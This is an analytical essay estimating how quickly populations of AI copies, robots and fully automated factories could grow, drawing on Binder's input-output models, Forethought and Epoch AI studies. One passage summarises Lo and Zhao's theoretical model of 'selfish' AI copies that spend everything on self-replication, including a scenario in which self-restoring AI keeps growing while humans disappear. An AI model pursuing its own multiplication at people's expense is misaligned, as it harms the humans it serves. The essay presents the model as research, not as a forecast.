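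If the full cost of a copy halves every year and competition passes the saving on to customers, the number of copies that can find work grows by a factor of 2^ε a year. That number doubles every year when ε is 1 and grows 2.8-fold when ε is 1.5. Copies can therefore keep multiplying at Hanson's low wages as long as they keep getting cheaper, even if they never earn much more than they cost. The growth rate then depends more on technical progress and outside investment than on reinvested profit. This possibility is a serious one, because the cost of a fixed level of AI performance has lately been falling by much more than half each year.

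Evidence on how customers respond to lower prices is only suggestive. 虎嗅网 reports that the number of generative AI and creative contracts on Upwork rose 90 percent in the year to early 2026 while average income per contract fell 13 percent, so total spending grew by about 65 percent. If the lower price had caused all of the increase in contracts, ε would be between 4 and 5. But many clients were new to these services, and some contracts may have been smaller. Income from the most basic AI work fell 28 percent over the same period, which looks more like saturation.

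New kinds of demand are appearing too. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours, though both companies have a commercial interest in that result. In PYMNTS's *The Wage to Wallet™ Index*, a September survey, 45 percent of digital freelancers had more work than a year earlier and 15 percent had less. Almost 29 percent had been asked to lower their rates because AI could do the work more cheaply, and 36.6 percent had been asked to fix or finish work produced by AI. Some of the new demand is therefore for people, and AI copies would earn money from it only once they could finish the work themselves.

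Copies can also buy from one another. An agent that runs a shop might pay another to design its website and a third to check its accounts, so demand would grow with the population. This trade raises revenue more than it raises the money available for growth. If outside customers spend $60 billion a year and the copies spend another $60 billion on each other's services, total revenue is $120 billion, but half of that is also a cost to some copy, so the population has only the outside $60 billion to spend on electricity and chips.

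Trade among copies helps if specialised copies get more done with the same compute, which lowers costs for all of them. It helps far more if copies, working through robots, also produce the electricity and the chips. The population then no longer needs outside customers, because it makes its own inputs, as in von Neumann's economy. Until then, its growth is limited by how much people and ordinary companies will pay it.

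### Models of the whole population

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) combines several of these effects in one simulation of the world economy. Investment buys chips and research, which together increase effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms). Compute used for training widens the range of tasks that AI can do, and compute used for running models supplies more "digital workers" for each task. The workers' output pays for further investment. New copies can therefore move into newly automated tasks, which partly addresses the concern that they will crowd into the old ones.

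GATE also includes factors that slow growth. Expanding the stock of chips quickly costs extra, some tasks are bottlenecks for the rest, and energy and heat limit total computation. An optional setting makes investors uncertain about how much compute automation requires, which would tend to reduce the huge immediate investment that is optimal in the standard version.

However, GATE doesn't show whether copies would be profitable for the companies that own them. It assumes a single planner who knows what is coming and chooses investment to maximise everybody's consumption over time. The planner has no competitors and doesn't mind if the price of AI work collapses, because cheap work is good for consumers. The model also simplifies demand, leaving out how people's spending shifts between goods as they get richer. If the technical assumptions are right, its fast growth is evidence that a larger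 AI population would be worth having, but much weaker evidence that private owners would pay for it.

Lo and Zhao study what determines growth when AI depends on people for repairs, without considering prices. In their model, a copy can spend all its resources on replicating itself or give up some of them to help people. Helping slows growth in normal times. But copies that share the same model and infrastructure can all fail together, and people may choose to restore the ones that were useful to them.

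In an example with invented numbers, a copy that spends everything on replication (a selfish copy) becomes two in a good year, and a copy that helps people becomes 1.5. In one year out of five, a shared failure leaves only a tenth of the selfish copies running, while people restore all the helpful ones. Over five years, a selfish lineage grows 1.6-fold and a helpful one 5.1-fold. A lineage in which 70 percent of copies help grows the most, 5.4-fold. Lo and Zhao show more generally that natural selection can favour such a mixture, because it grows fastest over the long run. So the population with the highest g in normal years may end up smaller than a more cautious one.

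The advantage disappears if people are bad at telling helpful copies from selfish ones, or if AI gets good enough at restoring itself. Population growth can also remove it, because people can restore only a limited number of copies after a failure. If they can restore a million, a population of a million recovers fully, but a population of 100 million recovers only 1% of its copies. So unless the copies can repair themselves, a larger population can lose more in each failure.

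Lo and Zhao also let the human population change. In their model, helpful AI makes it grow and selfish AI makes it shrink, more strongly as AI becomes more abundant. If the copies can't restore themselves, human decline weakens their growth, and the model's assumptions keep the human population from falling to zero. If the copies can restore themselves, AI can go on growing while the human population disappears. The amount of helpfulness that is best for AI growth can be too small for people to survive. Lo and Zhao don't present this theoretical result as a forecast, and their model's strongest assumption is that selfish copies do harm in proportion to their numbers.

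## How fast automated factories could reproduce themselves

A population of AI copies can't outgrow the supply of chips for long, however much it earns, and chips are already scarce. In December 2026, as work began on a new factory in Arizona, C.C. Wei, the chief executive of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, joked to customers, "I don't have any more wafers to share with you." Wafers are the silicon discs that factories cut into chips. According to Mint's *‘No more wafers’*, TSMC makes more than 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips. Packaging, the step that connects finished chips to each other, has also become a bottleneck.

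TSMC is building more factories, but each one needs specialised machines, steel, concrete and a lot of electricity. If orders for chip factories keep doubling, the firms that supply these things must expand too, and so must their own suppliers. Over the long run, AI hardware can grow only about as fast as this whole supply chain can expand.

The chain grows slowly now, mostly because people have to build and staff every new plant. If AI could do all of that work, using robots for the physical tasks, machines could make more machines without waiting for new workers, and physical production could grow very fast. Researchers call this an industrial explosion. To estimate its starting speed, they assume production technology stays roughly as it is today and ask how long a set of automated factories, mines and power stations would take to build a second set.

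### Two quick estimates

Davidson and Hadshar, writing for Forethought in 2025, estimated that robots able to do all physical work would at first double in number in about a year. The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years.

The estimate they trust more compares what factories make with what factories are worth. In 2022, US manufacturers used about $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment to produce $2.6 trillion of value added, which is the value of their output minus the materials and services they bought. If all of that value took the form of new buildings and equipment, making a second set would take

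5.4 ÷ 2.6 = 2.1 years

This estimate treats labour as free, although wages are very roughly half of the cost. Robots would cost something, but they would also work at night, and Forethought expects the extra hours to outweigh the cost. Complex factories often take more than a year to build, which lengthens the estimate a little. The biggest adjustment is for better management. Forethought guesses that putting very capable AI in charge of every plant could cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four, from about two years to between six months and a year.

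Two other corrections partly cancel. New machines can start work as soon as they are ready, so growth compounds at 2.6/5.4, or 0.48 a year, and the doubling time falls to 1.4 years. But machines wear out. If a tenth of the capital needs replacing each year, growth falls to 0.38 a year and the doubling time rises to 1.8 years. A more serious weakness is that the figures cover only manufacturing. Automated factories also need mines, power stations and roads, and if those need more capital per dollar of value added than factories do, the whole system grows more slowly than the factories could alone.

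Forethought's other estimate asks how long a humanoid robot takes to earn its own price. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot working day and night does three times as much, and one that matches the most productive workers doubles that again, so it earns $240,000 a year. If it costs $100,000 to make, it pays for itself in

100,000 ÷ 240,000 = 0.42 years, or five months

Forethought considers the five-month figure too short. A robot's price today covers only a small share of the cost of the factory that made it, because the factory will make robots for perhaps ten years. If the robot population doubles every year, each year's robots have to pay for a whole new set of factories, and the factory cost per robot rises tenfold. Builders would also have to finish those factories in weeks, which costs more and may not be possible. Both problems are smaller at a doubling time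 of about two years. Free AI labour would then lower the cost of making robots, perhaps by half, which shortens the doubling time to about a year. Forethought's main text gives that figure, but its appendix puts the initial doubling time at "a few years". The vaguer estimate better reflects how much such rough methods can establish.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes a similar payback argument and treats the result as a soft lower bound on growth. It argues that the number of robots could double within months even if robots had to finance their own expansion, and that outside investment would speed this up. The paper accepts that growth would then be limited by how quickly robots can be built, which a payback time doesn't measure. The payback time also assumes today's wages, but wages for work that robots can do would fall as robots multiplied.

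The robot's price is the most certain number in these calculations. Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming* reports that large Chinese makers now sell an equivalent of a machine that cost around $1 million in the mid-2000s for $50,000. The average cost of a humanoid from Unitree, one of these makers, fell 72 percent between 2023 and 2025, to roughly $23,000. A robot's earnings are much less certain. Robots that can do a task once often can't repeat it hundreds of times a day for years, and dust or grease makes this harder. A $50,000 robot that did a quarter of one manual worker's job would bring in $10,000 a year, and it might wear out before it had earned back its price.

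Humanoid robot production is growing quickly from a tiny base. Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026) puts AgiBot's shipments at 9,700 humanoids in the first half of 2026, or 43 percent of the world market. Its figures imply that about 22,500 were shipped worldwide in those six months, compared with about 18,000 in all of 2025. People run the companies and factories that make these robots, so this growth isn't yet evidence of how fast robots could reproduce themselves.

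### An economy with two industries

*The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder's 2026 series of posts, accounts for mines, power stations and all the other suppliers. He starts from input-output tables, official statistics of what each industry buys from every other industry. For example, a table gives the value of the steel and electricity used to make each dollar's worth of cars. Binder adds the equipment and buildings that each industry needs per dollar of output and how fast they wear out. He then calculates the von Neumann growth rate, the fastest rate at which an economy can grow if everything it makes goes back into making more.

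In a simple model, an economy makes only steel and machines. Each machine in a steel mill makes 10 tonnes of steel a year, and each machine in a machine factory uses 10 tonnes of steel a year to make one new machine. A tenth of all machines wear out each year, and robots do the work for free. If the economy starts with 100 machines, its growth rate depends on how it divides them between steel mills and machine factories.

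| Machines in steel mills | Machines in machine factories | Steel made | New machines | Growth after wear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 200 tonnes | 20 | 10% |
| 50 | 50 | 500 tonnes | 50 | 40% |
| 80 | 20 | 800 tonnes | 20 | 10% |

With 20 machines in the mills, most of the machine factories stand idle for lack of steel. With 80, steel piles up unused. An even split is best, and algebra gives the same answer. Let m be the number of machines made each year. They need 10m tonnes of steel, which takes m machines to produce, and making them takes another m, so the economy has 2m machines in all. The new machines have to cover wear and growth:

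m = 0.1 × 2m + g × 2m

So g is 0.4, and the economy doubles every 1.7 years. The calculation also shows that the economy can keep up this pace only with half its machines in each industry. An estimate based only on the machine factories, where each machine makes another in a year, would put growth at more than twice this rate.

Binder solves the same problem for 398 industries at once:

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

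Here x lists each industry's annual output. Ax is the part of that output other industries use up as materials, Dx replaces worn-out equipment and buildings, and gBx is the new capital that lets every industry expand at the rate g. A theorem about tables of this kind guarantees one highest g and one mix of industries that can sustain it.

### What the American tables give

The most recent detailed tables for the United States describe 2017. Binder combines them with official figures on private capital, then adds the public roads, water systems and power plants that firms rely on, which raises total capital from about $27 trillion to $34 trillion. He then assumes that robots and servers replace every worker. In his central case, a $30,000 robot body running nearly all the time does the physical work of about four people. Servers costing $425,000 each do the computing, and each replaces about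 130 people on Carlsmith's central estimate.

The result depends on how hard the economy works its equipment, since most plants stand idle for much of the week.

| Use of equipment | Growth rate g | Doubling time | g if robots and computing cost ten times as much | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in practice today | 0.56 | 1.2 years | 0.33 | 2.1 years |
| Full capacity within existing shifts | 0.72 | 0.97 years | 0.42 | 1.7 years |
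| Day and night, with stops for maintenance and cooling | 0.79 | 0.88 years | 0.46 | 1.5 years |
| Every hour of the week, with no stops | 1.26 | 0.55 years | 0.69 | 1 year |

Binder expects an economy run by robots to fall between the last two rows, because robots would do maintenance faster than people but machines would still need to cool. He assumes that a machine loses the same value each year however many hours it runs, but wear could be somewhat worse than that. If wear rose in proportion to output, he estimates that the growth rate would be about 0.09 lower in the last row and 0.025 lower in the row above it.

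In an economy growing at these rates, construction would make up 19.5 percent of output, compared with 4.7 percent in the United States today, and machinery 17.1 percent, compared with 1.1 percent. The economy would produce very little for people to consume.

Other rich countries' production methods give similar growth rates. Binder repeated the calculation with free labour for 17 of them and the United States, using coarser tables that divide each economy into 45 industries. Excluding Britain and Ireland, where he found faults in the data, the rates range from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France. The US rate is 0.54 on these tables and 0.61 on the detailed ones, so the other countries' figures are probably a little low too.

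Binder and Forethought both estimate about a year, but their estimates are not fully independent. Binder was one of two people who suggested that Forethought compare capital with value added, and both calculations use statistics from the same US agency.

Both also depend on full automation. Moorhouse interviewed Binder in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), and the person who reposted the interview on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that Binder's work shows that an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little evidence of how likely it is. That seems right, and Binder doesn't claim much more. He argues that economists who predict slow growth are in effect predicting that full automation won't happen, and he accepts that they may be right.

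Falling slightly short of full automation may not slow growth much. If people still had to do one task in 20, Binder reasons, workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran out of workers. At one doubling a year, that would take a little over four years, and he expects AI to have learned the remaining tasks by then. This assumes the freed workers can do the remaining tasks. If the last one is something like maintaining the machines that print the most advanced chips, most of them couldn't do it without years of training.

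### Why expensive robots matter less here

In the reinvestment example, each of the company's copies earns $50,000 a year above running costs on $50,000 of hardware. If the hardware cost ten times as much, this surplus would replace only two-fifths of the hardware that wears out, and the population would shrink by 15 percent a year. In Binder's economy, a tenfold rise in the cost of both robots and computing only slows growth.

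The difference arises because hardware is nearly the whole cost of adding a copy of an AI agent, while automated factories also need many other things to expand. In Binder's central case, robots make up only 1.4 percent of what the economy produces and data centres 0.5 percent. Most production goes into the buildings, machinery and metal that the robots work with, which don't become more expensive just because robots or data centres do.

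The steel-and-machines economy shows the size of the effect. Suppose that every machine needs a robot to operate it, and that building the robot takes a twentieth as much steel and machine time as building the machine. Without robots to pay for, the economy could make half a machine a year for each one it had. Now each new machine comes with a robot, the pair costs 1.05 times as much, and

g = 0.5/1.05 − 0.1 = 0.38

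If robots become ten times as expensive, each costs half as much as a machine. The pair costs 1.5, and

g = 0.5/1.5 − 0.1 = 0.23

Robots cost ten times as much as before, but a machine with its robot costs only 43 percent more.

Growth still falls by about two-fifths, both in this example and in Binder's table. In his August 2026 article, Binder wrote that a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips "would not impact the growth rate significantly", but his figures don't support that. At today's use of equipment, ten years of growth multiplies the economy by about 270 at a rate of 0.56 and by 27 at a rate of 0.33. The effect is bigger than a share of 1.9 percent would suggest because the tables count all output, including the steel and electricity that other industries use up. Only part of that output is available for expansion, and robots and chips take a larger share of that part.

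Carlsmith's range for the brain's computing power extends to a hundred times his central estimate. In the steel-and-machines economy, if a robot cost a hundred times as much, it would be as expensive as five machines, and the economy would slowly shrink. An industrial explosion therefore still requires cheap copies, but their cost could rise much further before growth stopped than in the reinvestment example, where the company stops growing once its hardware costs four times as much.

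Chips may hold back growth more than their small share implies, because the makers of chip-printing machines are slow to expand. Binder doubts that chips would constrain an economy that had already reached the best mix of industries, since it could make up for long waits by starting more chip plants earlier. He acknowledges that he hasn't examined the question in detail and that one of his broader industry categories could hide a bottleneck.

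Because data centres take up a small share of economic output, production of AI hardware, and with it the population of copies, could grow faster than the rest of the economy for a while. If that share rose from 0.5 to 16 percent, hardware production would double about five more times than the rest of the economy. After that, the two would have to grow at nearly the same pace.

### Building time and consumption

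For the growth rates in the table, Binder assumes that a machine starts work the day it is finished. In practice, machines have to be shipped and installed, and buildings can take years to construct. When Binder adds these delays, the delay for buildings has the largest effect on growth, because construction accounts for about half of all capital by value.

Binder starts from a growth rate of 0.79 per year for equipment that runs day and night, which doubles the economy every 10.5 months. If the average delay between paying for something and using it is about five weeks for equipment and half a year for buildings, the rate drops to 0.66 and the doubling time rises to 12.6 months. If the delay for buildings is two years, the rate drops to 0.48 and the doubling time rises to 17 months. Because builders pay in stages, a two-year average delay means a project that takes about four years. Tesla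 built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, an average delay of less than three months, though most factories take one to two years to build. Binder thinks robot crews working around the clock could finish a typical factory in three to six months.

Construction delays slow growth less here than they did for a population of very cheap copies, because an economy that doubles once a year doesn't grow much while a building goes up.

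Consumption could slow growth more than building time does. People would want some of the output for themselves, and economists have a standard formula for how much a patient planner would let them have:

g = (G − ρ)/η

G is the growth rate when everything is reinvested. ρ is the rate at which people discount the future, including for the chance that a disaster destroys their savings. η measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people consume more, and estimates of it run from about 1 to 2. If ρ is close to zero, the planner reinvests almost everything when η is 1, and the economy grows at about half its maximum rate when η is 2.

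Binder makes all these corrections one after another. In the row on mining and energy, Binder assumes that ores get worse and that the economy moves away from fossil fuels.

| What the calculation includes | Day and night, with stops | Every hour, no stops |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 (10 months) | 1.38 (6 months) |
| Plus the cost of robots and computing | 0.79 (11 months) | 1.26 (7 months) |
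| Plus more expensive mining and energy | 0.70 (12 months) | 1.20 (7 months) |
| Plus delays in building and installing | 0.59 (14 months) | 0.95 (9 months) |
| Plus consumption | 0.32 (26 months) | 0.57 (15 months) |

The last row is the least certain because it depends on what the owners of the machines want. Binder expects competition to push them to save more. Suppose two countries start at the same size and could each grow at 0.80 a year. If one reinvests everything and the other reinvests half, the first is about twice as large after two years. A country that fears its neighbour's army would find that gap hard to ignore. But an owner with no rival has less reason to keep building factories that only make more factories, and the formula doesn't predict who will end up in charge.

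### Production methods that suit machines

The 2017 tables describe an economy where labour was expensive and borrowing was cheap, so firms bought durable labour-saving machines and built workplaces for people. With robot workers, other methods would be more profitable. In a later part of the series, Binder lets the methods change, but only to techniques that exist or have existed. His central estimate of g rises to between 1 and 2 a year, a doubling time of four to eight months.

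For this calculation he gives each industry its own building and delivery times, sets them close to the fastest anyone has achieved, and removes all the time firms now spend waiting for permits. With the 2017 methods, that gives a growth rate of 0.68.

The simplest change is to leave out everything that exists only for the workers. Robots don't need offices, canteens or payroll departments, and their vehicles don't need driver's cabs. This change raises the growth rate to 0.88, and Binder is more confident in it than in any of the others. I expect it to hold up too, because official statistics list the value of office buildings separately for each industry, though Binder has to guess how much legal and accounting work an automated firm would still need.

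Better management adds less. In a typical manufacturing industry, a plant near the top gets about 50 percent more output from the same inputs than the average plant. Binder assumes that AI could close about a third of this gap, because studies attribute about that share of it to management, research, computers and education. The gap is well measured, but the split between savings in labour, which will be cheap anyway, and savings in machines and materials is an assumption.

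Cheaper, less durable equipment could raise the growth rate more. Suppose the steel-and-machines economy could build a machine for 30 percent less that lasted five years instead of ten. The yearly cost of owning a machine is its price times the sum of the interest rate and the rate of wear. At 5 percent interest, the durable machine costs 15 percent of its price a year and the cheap one costs 17.5 percent of that same price, so today's firms choose the durable one. In an economy that can grow by 40 percent a year, resources tied up in machines could otherwise grow at that rate, so 40 percent takes the place of the interest rate. The yearly cost is then 50 percent for the durable machine and 42 percent for the cheap one. Switching to the cheap machine would raise the growth rate from 40 to 51 percent a year.

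The logic is sound, but how far engineers could take it is mostly guesswork. Binder's limits for each type of equipment and building are estimates from Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and he says they aren't based on measurements. A building can be flimsier only up to a point, because the foundations still have to carry the load. Errors in individual estimates may partly cancel in the total.

Labour-intensive methods could also come back. Binder calculates that robots and computing would do a worker's job for about 8 percent of the current wage, so firms would use many more "workers" and fewer specialised machines. Economists have measured how firms substitute between labour and equipment only for small wage changes, and Binder extrapolates from those measurements to a fall of more than 90 percent. He warns readers not to take the numbers too seriously. With all four changes, the growth rate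 reaches 1.28 to 1.41 per year, depending on how flimsy the equipment can be, and the economy doubles in about six months.

Historical data provide a separate check on how much labour-intensive methods could help. The von Neumann growth rate calculated from American input-output tables, assuming free labour, has more than halved since 1947, when the tables begin. Over those decades firms replaced workers with machines, which raised output per worker but also the capital needed per tonne of product. Binder compares a 1947 steel mill that employs 50 people with a 2017 mill that employs five but needs far more machinery. The older mill is the better choice when labour costs almost nothing.

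He therefore lets his model choose the cheapest method from any of five years between 1947 and 2017 for the 97 goods he can compare across time. Some comparisons are reliable because the tables give physical quantities, such as tonnes or kilowatt-hours. Others rely on inflation-adjusted sales, which are weaker evidence of whether a 1987 machine tool could do the job of a 2017 one. When the model includes every comparison and all the other changes except the separate estimate of labour substitution, the growth rate reaches 1.69 to 1.84 and the doubling time falls below five months.

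Binder's best-supported combination uses only the physical comparisons and the removal of things built for people. It gives a growth rate of 1.12 per year, or a doubling time of a little over seven months, so reasonable data support the slow end of his range, around eight months. The fast end, around four months, requires the further speedups he estimates from flimsier equipment, better management and looser historical comparisons all to be real and to add together.

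Even the seven-month doubling time assumes that plants run day and night, construction proceeds at close to record speed, raw material costs stay constant and the owners consume none of the output. If the owners consumed enough to halve the growth rate from 1.12 to 0.56 per year, the economy would take 15 months to double.

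## From today's economy to a self-reproducing one

A fully automated economy could double every year or so once it had the right mix of industries. No country has that mix, which includes far more machinery production than the American economy has now. If robots able to do any job appeared tomorrow, growth would start slowly because they would have too few machine tools and too little steel and electricity.

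### A small automated sector inside the old economy

Binder first works out the delay with a toy model. Investors build a group of factories staffed entirely by robots, which reinvest everything they make. The old economy carries on as before but hands over a fixed share of its output each year as new investment:

dK/dt = gK + fY

K is the automated sector's capital and g is the rate at which that sector grows on its own. Y is the old economy's yearly output, which stays constant, and f is the share it hands over. Starting from nothing, the sector's capital after t years is

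K = (fY/g) × (e^(gt) − 1)

Total output has doubled when the automated sector produces as much as the old economy. If producing one dollar a year takes κ dollars of capital, that happens after

ln(1 + gκ/f)/g years

The United States invests about 18 percent of its GDP, including about 13 percent of GDP in physical capital such as buildings and equipment. Binder treats 13 percent as a rough upper limit for f, because most of the remaining output is consumer goods and services that robot factories can't use. At that share, the first doubling takes about five years. At 0.1 percent of GDP, it takes about twelve years.

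The next table applies the formula with κ set to 3, which is roughly the American ratio of capital to yearly output.

| Share of GDP invested | g = 0.3 | g = 0.6 | g = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 6.9 years | 4.5 years | 2.8 years |
| 1% | 15 years | 8.7 years | 4.9 years |
| 0.1% | 23 years | 12.5 years | 6.8 years |

When g is 0.6, cutting investment 130-fold delays the doubling by only eight years, the time the sector takes to grow 130-fold by itself. So a fast industrial explosion can happen without a whole country committing to it. A tenth of a percent of American GDP is about $30 billion a year, or around 3 percent of what the world spent on AI infrastructure in 2026.

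With 13 percent of GDP invested and g at 0.6, total output grows 6 percent in the first year, 10 percent in the second, 17 percent in the third and 26 percent in the fourth, with growth eventually approaching 82 percent a year. Economists could reasonably mistake the first two years for a strong investment boom.

The toy model assumes that the automated sector can spend its money on whatever it needs. It probably could at $30 billion a year, but at 13 percent of GDP it would be trying to buy far more machine tools than manufacturers make.

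### Why electricity comes last

Binder's fuller model divides the American economy into 71 industries, none of which can produce more than its equipment allows. An imaginary planner decides how much of each industry's capacity to use and where to build more, without letting anybody's consumption fall below today's level. Over a long enough period, the planner's final goal matters little, because the fastest way to get more of anything is to build up the fastest-growing mix of industries first and switch to the desired product at the end. Economists call this the turnpike theorem, because a long drive is quicker by motorway even if the motorway isn't on the direct route.

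In this model, machinery and metal production double within months because today's output is so small compared with what the planner wants. Construction takes somewhat longer. Utilities, mainly electricity, are the slowest of the industries that matter for growth. They are already large, so there is little spare output to redirect, and power plants need a lot of capital for what they produce. Binder uses utilities as his best single measure of the economy's size because everything else needs energy.

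| Years until utilities output reaches | 2 times today's | 4 times | 8 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment used as today, free labour | 4.1 | 5.8 | 7.2 |
| Equipment used as today, robots and computing at their estimated cost | 4.3 | 6.2 | 7.7 |
| Equipment used day and night with stops for maintenance, same costs | 2.4 | 3.8 | 4.9 |

The second doubling takes between 1.4 and 1.9 years, and by the third the economy is growing at close to its steady rate. Paying for robots and computing adds only a few months. Running plants day and night shortens the first doubling by almost two years, because it has the same effect as starting with more machines, when machines are scarcest.

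Prices would push a market economy in the same direction without a planner. Binder expects investors to outbid everybody else for machinery and construction workers, so physical goods would at first become more expensive, while agents' own work would become cheaper. Idle factories would start up again, and more people might work in factories during the boom than before it.

Scrapping existing buildings and equipment for parts wouldn't speed up the first doubling much. The United States has roughly $50 trillion of them, but most make things that people need, and much of the surplus is housing. Even with an unrealistically high recovery rate, scrapping would save a few months at most.

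### Saving and waiting

These results assume that new buildings come into use as soon as somebody pays for them, and that people get no richer while the economy grows. Binder relaxes both assumptions for the case where plants run day and night.

| Most that the economy reinvests | No delay | Half-year delay | One-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| As much as it can use | 2.4 years | 4.1 years | 5.6 years |
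| 50% of output | 2.6 years | 4.3 years | 5.8 years |
| 30% of output | 3.8 years | 5.3 years | 6.7 years |

The figures are times to the first doubling of utilities output. Saving more than about 70 percent of output makes no difference, because the industries that make machines and buildings can't expand any faster, no matter how much the planner spends. Saving less slows growth, but even an economy that consumes 80 percent of its output doubles its utilities output in less than six years if there is no delay. People who save heavily end up consuming more within a few years.

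Delay slows growth more here than in the steady state, where a half-year delay for buildings added about two months to a doubling time of under a year. At the start, nothing is under construction, so the planner invests in the first round of factories and then waits for them to be built. With half the output reinvested and a half-year delay, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second takes 2.3.

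Binder notes two errors in his model's starting conditions. The model assumes a mature robot workforce from day one, although builders would still be learning to use it, and this makes early growth too fast. It also starts with today's industries, which makes growth too slow, because companies would probably have built many more chip plants, power stations and robot factories by the time AI could do every job. It's unclear which error is bigger. Four to five years to a first doubling seems a fair central estimate if full automation arrives suddenly, but it may well arrive in pieces.

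### People working under AI direction

Growth could begin before there are many robots. Forethought describes an early phase in which AI plans and people do the physical work. Workers would wear cameras and microphones, or just carry phones, and an AI system would advise them as they worked. It could also use the recordings to redesign a factory's processes, and coordinate thousands of people on a construction project by adjusting the plan whenever somebody fell behind. This phase only requires AI's cognitive skills to improve, so it could come years before capable robots.

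Forethought multiplies three gains to estimate the effect:

- About 2 times from more productive workers, since the best manual workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average.
- About 3 times from better organisation, since the top firms are about three times as productive as the average one.
- About 2 times from extra hands, as people whose office work AI has taken over move into manual jobs.

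The product is 12, which Forethought rounds down to 10. Forethought argues that physical output could rise this much within a few years.

That looks too high. The first two gains overlap, because the top firms presumably hire better workers and probably own better machines too. Binder estimates that better management could add only about 17 percent, and using that instead of Forethought's factor of 3 cuts the total to less than fivefold.

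Ten times the output would also need roughly ten times the electricity and steel. In Binder's model, utilities take 4.9 years to grow eightfold even with robots doing all the work around the clock. Good advice could cut waste, so output could grow somewhat faster than its inputs, but probably not several times faster. The extra workers would be most useful on night shifts in plants that now stand idle at night, and in building the power stations and machine-tool factories that limit how fast everything else can grow.

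### How many robots, and how soon

Binder's model starts with almost no robots. With factories running day and night, the number of robots passes 20 million in about four years and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth. Each robot does the work of about four people, so the first 20 million would do the work of 80 million people, or about half of the American workforce.

A separate estimate starts from components. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for Epoch AI, put humanoid production in 2025 at about 16,000 and asked which parts would run out first if demand suddenly became enormous. Cameras, batteries and bearings wouldn't, since factories already make them by the billion or close to it. The scarce part is the precision reducer, a set of gears that sits between a motor and a joint and trades speed for force. A typical humanoid in their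 calculation needs six reducers of one type, and the world makes about 3 million of those a year:

3,000,000 ÷ 6 = 500,000 humanoids a year

That is 30 times the 2025 output. Reducers are much easier to make than chips because they don't need clean rooms, and Chinese suppliers are expanding quickly. The other limit is building new factories, which takes 6 to 9 months in China if money is no constraint, and usually two years or more in the West. Labour is a minor problem by comparison. Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas, and those plants would need 40,000 people to build and up to 120,000 to run.

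If demand took off at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think that factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and that 5 to 10 million is plausible. They assume production starts at about 200,000 a year. If it grew from there at a constant rate and continued to do so for a fourth year, the total would be 13 to 28 million robots in the plausible range and 4 to 8 million in the clearly achievable range. Binder's 20 million is in the middle of the plausible range but well above the clearly achievable one. Binder includes robots that help to build robots, which Denain and Rivière leave out, so the estimates are reasonably consistent for the first four years, but comparing them beyond that is not informative.

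Past emergencies are the best evidence that such a rapid build-up is possible. American fighter plane output grew 1.25-fold a year before the country mobilised for the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year once it had. Synthetic rubber output went from no growth to 4.65-fold a year, the fastest case in Denain and Rivière's list, though building that industry still took four years. In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Todd notes that if output doubles every year, it takes 17 years to go from 10,000 robots a year to a billion. He guesses that help from superintelligent AI could make the build-up 2 to 10 times faster, and thinks a billion robots within five years is possible. Starting from 10,000, that would require output to double about every three and a half months, faster than wartime synthetic rubber output, which doubled about every five and a half months.

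Ordinary factories run by people could produce many robots without any self-reproduction. Zaccone, Tunstall and Ausubel (2026), in *When will androids outnumber humans?*, treat the two processes separately. In their scenario, which they base on outside forecasts, conventional manufacturing takes the world from about 10,000 humanoids in 2025 to a billion in 2050. Robots that build robots can expand their own numbers only if

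(r/δ) × e^(Ka) > 1

Here r is the number of new robots that each robot's work adds per year when there are few robots, and δ is the share of robots that wears out each year. The stock of robots, in billions, is a, and K measures how much a larger stock raises each robot's productivity.

Suppose each robot adds 0.1 robots a year, robots last eight years (so δ is 0.125), and K is 0.5. The population can't replace itself until conventional factories have built about 450 million robots. If each robot added 0.13 a year instead, there would be no threshold. Like the minimum number of agents in Crawley and Tanaka's model, the threshold is very sensitive to its inputs, and nobody has data on any of them. Binder's figures imply that a fully automated economy would be far past this threshold. The threshold matters more for a half-automated economy, in which robots still need a lot of human help to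 make another robot.

### Whether chip-making can keep up

Readers of Binder's first post pointed out that advanced chip-making is extremely complex and slow to expand, which may be the most serious physical objection. One reader doubted that any amount of money could double chip-making capacity every year. Binder answered that builders can start more plants earlier, but this works better for an economy that already has the right mix of industries than for one still building it. The same reader suggested that the shortage of capacity might appear only after, say, the fourth doubling.

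A rough calculation supports that timing. If each robot needed as much computing power as Carlsmith's central estimate for the human brain, 20 million robots working around the clock would need about 5 million H100s, or 80 million at the much lower speeds that Epoch AI assumes chips reach in practice. The world's stock was 15 million in January 2026 and would reach 80 million before the end of 2027 if it kept growing 2.6-fold a year. But 300 million robots could need up to 1.2 billion, which the stock would take more than four and a half years from January 2026 to reach at that rate, even if every chip went to robots.

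Another reader proposed using older kinds of chips, which don't need the machines that print the finest circuits. That would help with supply, but older chips use more electricity for the same work, and the electricity industry grows more slowly than any other. The objection is therefore a reason to expect a slowdown some years in, and it is much stronger for AI agents, whose main cost is hardware, than for factories.

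### Tasks that resist automation

Even if most jobs went to machines, the remaining ones could hold back the rest. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, call these tasks weak links. Their model uses an elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. They set it at 0.3, which means not easily. If machines become infinitely good at tasks that account for a share s of GDP, and nothing else changes, output rises by a factor of

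(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

When AI does all cognitive work, which they put at a third of GDP, output rises by only 18 percent. When machines do 95 percent of all tasks, output rises about 3.6-fold. Binder gets a 20-fold rise from the same 95 percent, mainly because he lets the freed workers move to the remaining tasks.

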